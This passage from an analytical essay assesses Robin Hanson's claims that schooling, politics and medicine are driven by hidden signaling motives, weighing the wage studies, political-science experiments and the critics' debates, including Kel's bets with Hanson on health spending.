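*Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments* (Aryal, Bhuller and Lange, 2022) tried to separate the two theories using a school reform in Norway. Between 1960 and 1975 the country raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and municipalities made the change at different times. The paper compared men who grew up in the main town of a local labor market with men who grew up in the smaller municipalities around it. Employers probably knew when the law had changed in the main town. If a boy there stayed in school because he had to, they could infer nothing about his ability from the extra years, and would pay him more only if those years had made him more productive. Employers were much less likely to know the date for each of several hundred small municipalities. They might think a boy from one of those had chosen to stay on, and would pay him partly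 for that until they learned how good he was.

For men from the small municipalities, an extra year of school raised pay a lot at first, but the effect fell to about 5.5 percent after 15 years of work. For men from the main towns, it averaged 8.8 percent and didn't change much over a career. Putting the two groups together, Aryal and colleagues estimated a lifetime return of 7.9 percent for each year of schooling, with 70 percent due to higher productivity and 30 percent to signaling. The split depends on their assumption about what employers knew. It also comes from a reform that kept teenagers in school for two more years, so it may not hold for university degrees.

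Kaymak (2025), in *Quantifying the Signaling Role of Education*, compared occupations and got a similar figure for signaling's share, 23 percent. Employers find out quickly who is good in some jobs, but take years in others. A signal is worth more in the slower jobs, so people of the same ability should get more schooling before entering them. Although signaling's share was small, Kaymak calculated that if employers could see ability directly, people would leave school earlier and choose better-suited occupations, and that this would be worth 7.6 percent of lifetime earnings.

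Kejriwal and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in December 2025. They followed a large sample of Americans over time and used each person's history of earnings and schooling to estimate his or her unmeasured skills. About 47 percent of the apparent return to schooling was ability bias, meaning that people who stay in school longer would have earned more anyway. Finishing a degree, which represents signaling, accounted for 39 percent, and years of schooling for 14 percent. Schooling doesn't cause the ability bias, and if we leave it out, signaling makes up 74 percent of the remainder. Almost all of the signaling effect came from the college degree.

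If we judge by pay, the American figures support Hanson's claim that school isn't about learning, but the Norwegian figures contradict it.

### Why the usual data can't settle it

Kejriwal and colleagues count the whole effect of a diploma as signaling, but an earlier simulation by Huntington-Klein gives a reason not to. In it, a million students start college with the same ability. Each year every student learns a random amount, and the university fails the tenth of the class who learned least. Employers pay each group of leavers a wage equal to its average ability. The second year of college raised pay by 28 percent, the third by 31 percent and the final year by 115 percent. Since the students all started with the same ability, this large sheepskin effect came from the diploma certifying what they had learned in college.

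Evidence for learning can mislead in the same way. When a top economics program in Colombia cut its required coursework, its graduates earned less. They may have lost useful skills, but leading employers in the region also gave applicants written exams that covered the dropped material, so perhaps the graduates were just as good at the job and did worse on the exam. Evidence from employer learning is ambiguous too. Huntington-Klein takes from Caplan the argument that a degree can get someone a first job he doesn't deserve, and the training there can make him worth his salary by the time anyone checks.

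The human capital and signaling theories are hard to test against each other because both are about "ability", which covers anything that makes a person a better worker, and nobody has a full list. If tests show that students learned little in college, a believer in human capital can say that college taught them to hand things in on time. If someone asks why employers don't replace degrees with a cheap test, a believer in signaling can say that degrees also show conscientiousness. Huntington-Klein concludes that the evidence rules out a share of zero or 100 percent for either theory but can't narrow it much further. He would rather have economists measure how much one person's schooling benefits other people, which is what a government needs to know before subsidizing schooling.

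He accepts that a study can separate the two theories when something unusual happens, such as a change in schooling that employers don't see, and the Norwegian reform comes close to that. But he objects that the result may hold only for those pupils in that country. Estimates range from 23 to 74 percent, which gives his objection some support, although the studies differ as much in method as in setting.

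### What students want from school

None of these studies measures students' motives. A student who wants a good job has a reason to get a degree whether employers pay for skills or for a signal. The workers in Spence's example know why they study, so his model does not support the claim that people are unaware of the purpose of schooling.

Kel doubts that the purpose is hidden. He thinks anyone at university will tell you they are there to get a job. Simler and Hanson answer that people talk differently in public, where they usually justify spending more on schools by pointing to learning and its benefits to society. That difference is real, but it may only show that people choose arguments to suit their audience.

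Kel also offers ordinary explanations for the puzzles. Few students know they could sit in on lectures at Stanford, and those who do may feel like free riders. Students welcome a cancelled class because the teacher will compress the material and the exam will be the same. Useless subjects survive because legislators honestly believe in them, and students don't foresee how much they will forget.

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that it is too easy to make up a separate explanation for each puzzle. Each explanation needs its own assumptions, and the more there are, the less likely they are all true. Five independent assumptions that are each 80 percent likely have only a 33 percent chance of all being right. This is a good argument for preferring signaling to many separate explanations. But Kel disputed only that people hide the signaling, and a simpler theory of why degrees pay doesn't address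 that.

*The Elephant in the Brain* attributes only part of schooling to signaling. Schools also look after children while their parents work, and give people a place to make friends and contacts. Simler and Hanson add two less flattering functions. One is propaganda, since states use schools to make children patriotic. They call the other domestication, because years of bells, deadlines and instructions get children used to adult lives in which they have to take orders and sometimes give them.

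Domestication complicates these estimates, because employers value people who turn up on time and do as they are told. If school makes people like that, it raises their productivity, and the gain would count as human capital in a study like the Norwegian one. Some of the 70 percent that Aryal and colleagues credit to productivity could therefore come from training in obedience. People don't usually mean that when they say school is about learning, so Hanson could be partly right about school even if he is wrong about signaling.

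### The argument about politics

*Politics isn't about Policy* begins with high school elections. Students get excited about electing a class president, although they have little idea what policies, if any, a class president can influence. People call these elections popularity contests. If an athlete wins, athletes gain status, and if your girlfriend's brother wins, you do too. Having a vote also shows that others should take you into account when they form coalitions.

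Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias that adult politics works in much the same way. News coverage of elections is mostly about the candidates' personalities, styles and friends. Hanson thinks voters care about policies mainly as clues to a candidate's character and allies, rather than using character as an easy clue to what the candidate will do in office. When people do care about a policy for its own sake, he argues, they care which groups it honors. In his examples, they want national health care so that the sick poor will feel cared for, military action so that foreigners will show respect, deregulation as a mark of respect for hardworking businesspeople, and gay marriage as a sign that society accepts gay people.

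Hanson thought this explained three facts. Voters tend to prefer proportional representation, which gives each group seats in line with its share of the vote. Many people refuse to vote if no candidate has earned their respect. And very few are interested in reforms that would plausibly lead to better-informed policy.

The third fact is the strongest evidence, because someone who mainly wanted good policy ought to care how governments choose it. But all three have other explanations. Proportional representation also gives a group more influence over policy. A single vote almost never decides an election, so even someone who cares only about policy can reasonably stay home. And voters may ignore clever reforms because they can't tell which ones would work.

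Hanson hadn't always thought this way. Caplan recalled on Econlib in 2009 that when Hanson arrived at George Mason about ten years earlier, he insisted on explaining every political phenomenon with "a story without fools". Caplan says it took a couple of years of arguing about irrational voters to change Hanson's mind. As evidence, he quoted a newer post in which Hanson wrote that politicians mainly want credit for appearing to do what voters like. Hanson added that achieving something everyone likes is hard, and that complicated policies make it easier to arrange who gets the credit and who gets the blame.

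That post does seem to depend on voters being easy to fool. The 2008 argument doesn't, at least not obviously, because if your vote won't change the outcome, it isn't foolish to use it to show whose side you are on.

Hanson later wrote on Overcoming Bias that he hadn't known how many respected thinkers, among them Machiavelli, Hume, Marx and Weber, had concluded before him that choosing policies to achieve agreed goals is only a minor part of politics.

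### Party loyalty against policy

Voters' opinions usually match their party's positions, so researchers struggle to tell which of the two voters follow. Donald Trump made this easier by taking both sides of many issues during his 2016 campaign. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used his statements in a survey experiment. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, they randomly divided 1,300 Americans into three groups and asked them about issues such as abortion, guns, immigration and the minimum wage. One group read only the questions. The second first read that Trump had taken the liberal position, such as supporting a minimum wage of over $10 an hour, and the third first read that he had taken the conservative one.

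Many people moved toward whichever position they had been told was Trump's. Strong Republicans, self-described conservatives, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics moved the most, even when the position was liberal. Barber and Pope concluded that group loyalty is a stronger motive than ideological principle.

In *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope (2023) later tested whether people hold firm on the issues they care about. They had 978 people rate the importance of 20 issues and, some weeks later, answer questions on them with or without a statement about Trump's view. Answers ran from −1 (conservative) to 1 (liberal). Hearing that Trump held the liberal position moved Republicans toward it by 0.32 on issues they didn't care about at all and by 0.22 on issues they cared about very much. Caring seems to have weakened the effect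 by about a third, though the margins of error overlap a good deal. When Trump's position was conservative, the Republicans who cared most moved furthest toward it, which suggests that they had views of their own and he strengthened them.

This is good evidence that many people's policy opinions are easily changed, but it is less clear that loyalty changes them. Someone who knows little about the minimum wage but trusts Trump's judgment could sensibly treat his support for raising it as a reason to agree, and people who knew little were among those whose opinions changed most. Agreeing with a president in a survey also requires no sacrifice, and Barber and Pope admit that they can't tell whether people were following the party or Trump himself.

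Anthony Fowler, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thinks the case for blind party loyalty is generally weak. In *Partisan Intoxication or Policy Voting?* (2020), he disputes the view that attachment to a party acts on voters like a drug, arguing that much of the evidence for it would look the same if people voted on policy. A Republican who votes for Republicans for thirty years may be loyal to the team, or may have wanted lower taxes all along. The two explanations rarely predict different behavior. They did when the American South moved from the Democrats to the Republicans, and Fowler thinks policy explains that shift better. His survey experiments with hypothetical candidates also favored policy voting on balance.

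A critic who reexamined the southern shift and the survey experiments found that voters respond less to policy than Fowler had reported. Fowler defended his conclusions in *Defending Sober Voters against Sensationalist Scholars* (2020). Part of the dispute is about indirect effects. If belonging to a party shapes someone's views on taxes, and he then votes based on those views, he is voting on policy, but party loyalty has influenced his vote indirectly.

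Both sides could also be right about different voters. *Moderates*, another of Fowler's papers, which he discussed in an interview with the Niskanen Center, finds that people whose views really lie between the two parties are the ones who switch sides and matter for election results. Most votes might then be shows of loyalty while policy still helped decide who won. That would fit Hanson's formula, which is about what drives most of a behavior, but politics would be much more about policy than his slogan suggests.

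An obvious next step would be to change people's party loyalty in an experiment and see whether their opinions follow, but nobody has found a reliable way to do it. Coppock, Green and Porter (2026) write that political scientists have failed to isolate anything that makes people change party, and they include their own early attempts among the failures. The messages that researchers can show to a random half of a sample are weak influences compared with something like the Voting Rights Act. Coppock, Green and Porter also accept Fowler's point that people may stay with a party because of their views on the issues.

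Economists who study schooling have a model they can test against wages, although they disagree about whether signaling accounts for a quarter of the return to schooling or three-quarters. Hanson offered no such model of politics, and votes are weak evidence of motive because someone who wants conservative policies will usually vote the same way as someone who just wants the conservatives to win.

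## How rationalists took up the style, and whether it is cynical or untestable

Many of the people who borrowed Hanson's style of explanation were rationalists, a loose community around LessWrong, a forum devoted to thinking more clearly. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had earlier written alongside Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. By 2018 people who followed this circle were using Hanson's name as an adjective. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described *The Elephant in the Brain* as "a sort of Hansonian sequence", using LessWrong's word for a series of essays that build on each other. Even Kel, in his rejoinder to Hanson, *Ad hoc explanations* (2018), wrote of "clever Hansonian institutional design", meaning institutions that cater to hidden motives. The formula "X is not about Y" had also become a running joke. In Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception (Ep.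 35)* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen recited four of Hanson's claims of this form and asked him what podcasts are not about.

Mowshowitz scored the book on each of its ten areas of life and accepted about 90 percent of its claims. As Hanson noted in *Elephant in the Brain Reviews* (2018), nearly all the disagreement was about conversation and consumption, where Mowshowitz accepted only half.

Simler and Hanson think people talk mainly to show off what they know. As evidence, they say that people don't keep track of who owes whom information, and that speakers have to stay on topic even if they know something more important. Mowshowitz answered that people do remember who told them something valuable. He also said that staying on topic makes information more useful, since someone deciding what to have for dinner gains nothing from hearing the capital of Brazil. On consumption, Simler and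 Hanson imagine a world where nobody can notice other people's possessions, and predict that lavish living rooms would eventually disappear. Mowshowitz said he would still want a nice living room because he spends much of his life in it.

Hanson replied that Mowshowitz seemed to value variety and information more than most people do, and that the book is about average motives. That may be true, but neither man had measured what the average person values.

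Mowshowitz was even more cynical about medicine than Hanson, and gave that chapter a score of 110 percent. He had run a medical start-up and found that customers cared more about how a research report looked than what it contained, even when they had nobody in their lives to impress. This is a good reason to doubt that they mainly wanted to be healthy, but an odd reason to think they were showing that they cared, since there was no one to show.

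Believing the theory made everyday life harder for some readers. In 2010 a LessWrong user who believed that medicine is often more about signaling care than about health wrote that it had become hard to fuss over a sick friend or relative. Fussing on purpose felt fake and manipulative, but other people took the lack of fuss to mean that the user didn't care. One person advised sending the signal anyway when it took little effort. Another replied that a band-aid on a knee stands in for physical affection, which people really need.

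If Hanson is right that ignorance of our motives is useful, this is roughly what should happen to someone who loses that ignorance. Kieran McCarthy, another reviewer, asked why Hanson and Simler would recommend learning about our motives if evolution hid them because knowing them hurts us. Hanson answered that they had never promised most people a net gain, and that the main benefit is for people who make policy.

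But the LessWrong user also drew a conclusion that the theory doesn't support. Even if people fuss over the sick because their ancestors won allies that way, someone who fusses over a friend today may just be worried about him.

### Evolved purposes and personal motives

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Cynicism in Ev-Psych (and Econ?)*, had already warned against confusing evolutionary reasons with personal ones. He accepted that people have complex emotions because those emotions helped their ancestors leave descendants, but denied that the emotions are therefore a cover for a plan to leave descendants. A day later he asked writers to distinguish "people are adapted to do X because it signaled Y" from "people do X because they expect it to signal Y".

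The two statements can predict different behavior. Suppose managers are rude to subordinates to signal status. If evolution built in the rudeness, a manager might be just as rude in an anonymous comment online, where he has no status to gain. If his brain is working out how to look important, consciously or not, he should be rudest in front of the people he most wants to impress.

Yudkowsky's most striking example was parental grief. *Human Grief* (Crawford, Salter and Lang, 1989) compared the grief people feel for children of different ages with the number of offspring such children could expect to have. Yudkowsky, relying on a summary of the results, wrote that grief closely followed the number expected in a hunter-gatherer society rather than a modern one. A parent calculating the loss to his genes would use today's figures, and would feel nothing for a child he knew to be sterile. So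 Yudkowsky thought the grief was as sincere as it seems, although natural selection shaped it.

Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood him, and that he tends to discuss more distal causes. Yudkowsky then quoted an earlier exchange about Raymond Smullyan, a logician who wrote popular puzzle books. Yudkowsky had said that Smullyan used informal language because he wanted people to understand his puzzles, and Hanson had answered that humans evolved to do what signals high status and, when possible, to believe they do it for nobler purposes. Hanson now said that Smullyan may well have consciously wanted to be understood. Anna Salamon, another LessWrong writer, asked whether Hanson meant that informal language was a poor way to explain the puzzles. Her question matters because if informal language explains them well, the stated purpose already accounts for Smullyan's choice.

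The boundary is less sharp than Yudkowsky wanted. Salamon pointed out that people acquire a fear of heights easily, which suggests that evolution prepared them for it, but the fear also depends on past falls and on what they believe about a particular cliff. Hanson agreed that most behavior mixes evolved, unconscious and conscious strategies, and he wanted a general word for all three. Such a word makes sense when nobody knows the mixture, but we can't use it to predict whether the manager will be rude when he is anonymous.

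Hanson was frustrated that people took his claims personally. In *'About' Isn't About You*, he imagines announcing that the sky is the roof of a cave held up by trees, and his listeners protesting that they have always supported trees. Similarly, people who hear that politics isn't about policy tend to argue that they are exceptions. Hanson writes that he is describing how we all violate norms we all give lip service to, and isn't trying to shame anyone.

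Accusing everyone is gentler than accusing one person, but it is still an accusation. Hanson's wording makes it more personal. He told Cowen that people say they are trying to do one thing, while "what we're really trying to do" is often something more selfish. A listener would be right to take this as a claim about his own aims.

In a post that Caplan quoted on Econlib (2017), Hanson compared his explanations to saying that people eat because they would starve without nutrition. Hunger moves them to eat, but almost nobody objects to the explanation from nutrition. The example is a little awkward because Hanson had put "Food isn't about Nutrition" on the 2008 list. People accept the nutrition explanation because it doesn't suggest that their hunger is a pretense, whereas telling a man that he takes his wife to the doctor to prove his loyalty suggests that his concern is a pretense. Caplan,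 who says Hanson taught him a great deal about signaling, called their difference on this subject "a fundamental disagreement".

Hanson holds cynical beliefs by his own definition. He writes in *The Cynic's Conundrum* that a belief is cynical if it attributes low motives to people, or hypocrisy about their motives. A cynic can hold such a belief and still grant that high motives dominate people's conscious thoughts. Hanson distinguishes this from a cynical mood, which is rude, unhappy and complaining, and he can fairly say that he doesn't share the mood. Yudkowsky suspected that people often act cynical to show off their sophistication, which is itself a Hansonian explanation and about as hard to test as the others.

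### What would not be a signal

The physicist Jess Riedel thought the basic ideas of *The Elephant in the Brain* were profound and "probably mostly true", but he worried about how easily they fit any observation. An expensive suit signals wealth, while blue jeans signal egalitarian values because they are cheap and durable and make differences in wealth harder to see. Riedel asked what Simler and Hanson would not interpret as signaling.

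Riedel asked what evidence would count against a signaling explanation. Hanson replied in *Elephant in the Brain Reviews* that people obviously pay a lot of attention to how others will interpret their clothes. That is true, but it doesn't answer Riedel's question. If the same theory accounts for both suits and jeans, it doesn't predict which a person will wear.

Cowen ran into the same difficulty. He asked how much of human behavior can be traced to signaling, and Hanson said "well over 90 percent" in a rich society. When Cowen asked for an exception, Hanson chose scratching your butt. Cowen suggested that introverts seem to do the opposite of signaling. Hanson answered that introverts may be showing that they have little hidden beneath their shell, so anyone who gets past it can trust them. Extroverts presumably signal too, so it is hard to see what personality would be evidence against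 his view.

A signaling explanation becomes testable when someone says in advance who is sending the signal, who is supposed to notice it, and what would make the sender stop. If people wear jeans to look egalitarian, they should care less about wearing them when alone or among people who don't associate jeans with equality. Riedel wanted the book to propose experiments like this, for which defenders of the ordinary motive would predict a different result. Hanson replied that Riedel wanted a longer book.

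Kel tried to draw such a prediction from the theory of medicine. He suggested that if medical care shows affection, as Hanson's comparison with a box of chocolates suggests, people should give it to each other as a gift. Kel didn't expect Hanson to accept that the theory implied this. Hanson could reasonably reply that people do give each other medical care when they are sick, but then the two would have to agree on what counts as a gift before they could test the prediction.

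### Many small assumptions or one large one

Kel offered an ordinary explanation for why people buy too much medicine. People care about their own health and about their friends and families. The body is complicated, and experimenting on it is difficult and often unethical. Most people recover from most illnesses anyway, so useless herbs and rituals seem to work. Kel observed that Roman engineering was far ahead of Roman medicine, and suggested the reason was that buildings follow simple mechanical principles. He thinks surgery and dentistry advanced furthest for the same reason.

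Hanson objected that ignorance could make people buy too little medicine just as easily as too much. Kel responded with a survey in which doctors thought that about 20 percent of care was unnecessary, and said they provided it because they feared lawsuits and because patients pressed them. Kel also cited research finding that doctors and patients both tend to overestimate the benefits of treatments and underestimate the harms.

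Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that a general bias toward optimism can't be the reason people buy too much medicine, because they can't buy too much of everything. Kel said he had already explained that medicine is special because its complexity keeps people from discovering their mistakes. I would expect the same errors in financial advice and nutrition, and Kel named both.

Kel has the stronger argument here, because the studies he cites measured the errors and found that they tend to go in the direction his argument requires. His point about the fear of lawsuits is weaker, since Hanson wanted to explain a mistake that recurs across countries and centuries.

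This dispute rests on an argument Hanson also made about schooling, that a single purpose is a better explanation than many separate assumptions. Invented numbers show when the argument works. Suppose Kel's explanation needs four independent assumptions, each 80 percent likely. The chance that all four are true is 0.8^4, or about 0.41. Suppose also that a hidden motive to show care starts out 20 percent likely and needs one further assumption, also 80 percent likely. The chance that both are true is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The simpler theory is less likely here, and it would be more likely only if the hidden motive started out more than 51 percent likely (0.41 divided by 0.8).

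Kel made essentially this argument in reply. He wrote that his assumptions were close to certain and that people already believed them, while Hanson's theory was new and should start with a much lower probability.

Hanson can reply that the book covers ten areas of life, and he has to assume a tendency toward hidden motives only once for all of them. Suppose each area needs four new ordinary assumptions, or just one if the hidden motive is real. With the same invented numbers, the ordinary explanations still lead after two areas, by 0.17 to 0.13, but the hidden motive leads after three, by 0.10 to 0.07.

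This helps Hanson only if the areas share a motive. Showing loyalty to a sick friend, showing an employer that you work hard and showing that a fight is only play are different purposes, and each may need its own assumptions. Kel's assumptions also overlap, since he uses the same biases to explain medicine, education and financial advice. The numbers cover only how plausible each theory is before considering the evidence. A theory that predicts the evidence better should become more plausible relative to its rival, so it matters a lot whether signaling makes specific predictions.

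### Betting on health spending

Kel predicted that as people learn more about which treatments work, wasteful care will disappear and health spending will fall as a share of GDP in most developed countries. He reasoned that if people buy medicine to show that they care, the waste should continue. He proposed a $200 bet, at odds favorable to Hanson, that within five to ten years the evidence would favor his own explanation over hidden motives.

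Hanson thought that would be too hard to judge. He offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that health spending would rise as a share of GDP over the next ten years in the richest quarter of countries. Kel objected that medical research can take decades to change what doctors do, and proposed two other bets of $10,000. Kel would win the first if no country was spending more than 21 percent of GDP on health by the end of 2038, and the second if no developed country was spending more than 16.1 percent in 2058.

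The United States spent 17.2 percent of GDP on health in 2024, Canada 11.3 percent and the United Kingdom 11.1 percent, according to OECD figures in EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Spending Reached 17.2% of GDP as Coverage Models Differ*. The average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 9.3 percent. The American share is well below Kel's limit for 2038 but above his limit for 2058. His terms imply that it was about 17.9 percent in 2018, but he may have used a different measure, so the 2024 figure doesn't show that the share has fallen. *Digging Into the Money Behind the US Healthcare System* (Zuraw and Rayasam, 2026) describes health care as a growing share of the American economy.

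None of these bets would settle the argument about motives. Kel could win the 2038 bet even if the American share rose by three percentage points, although he had predicted a fall. A rise wouldn't be specific evidence for Hanson's theory either, because aging populations and new treatments could also raise spending. Parduhn (2026), in *US health spending spikes to $5.7T in 2025, though growth should moderate*, reports that government actuaries put American health spending at $5.7 trillion in 2025. They attributed the faster growth to people using more care, and spending on prescription drugs, including GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, grew especially fast. If people are spending more because a drug works, that is evidence that medicine is about health.

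### The charge of overreach

John Lanchester reviewed Simler and Hanson's *The Elephant in the Brain* in The New Yorker in 2018. He accepted that our motives are often not what they seem, but not that hidden motives explain everything, and he saw the book as an example of the "intellectual overextension" often found in economics. The economist Steven Landsburg, who thought the book "genuinely terrific", called the review "boneheaded".

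Lanchester's charge is unfair to the book's more careful passages, which allow for several motives in each area of life. It is fairer as a response to what Hanson said on Conversations with Tyler, where he gave the figure of well over 90 percent. Only weeks earlier, he had conceded to Kel that he and Simler hadn't proven that the hidden motives they propose are central. This surprised Kel, who wrote that he had thought the book's claims were far more confident. The 90 percent figure is also ambiguous. Hanson told Cowen that almost everything we do has a big signaling part, which could be true even if signaling were the main purpose of only a few activities.

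Critics also complain that the book leans on social psychology, where other researchers have often failed to reproduce well-known results. This matters most for the claims about self-deception, which depend on psychological experiments, though reassuringly the result of the Munich experiment on confidence held up a second time. It matters less for medicine and schooling, where the main evidence comes from wages, school reforms and insurance trials that gave some patients free care. Those studies are disputed too, but their findings don't depend on psychology experiments.
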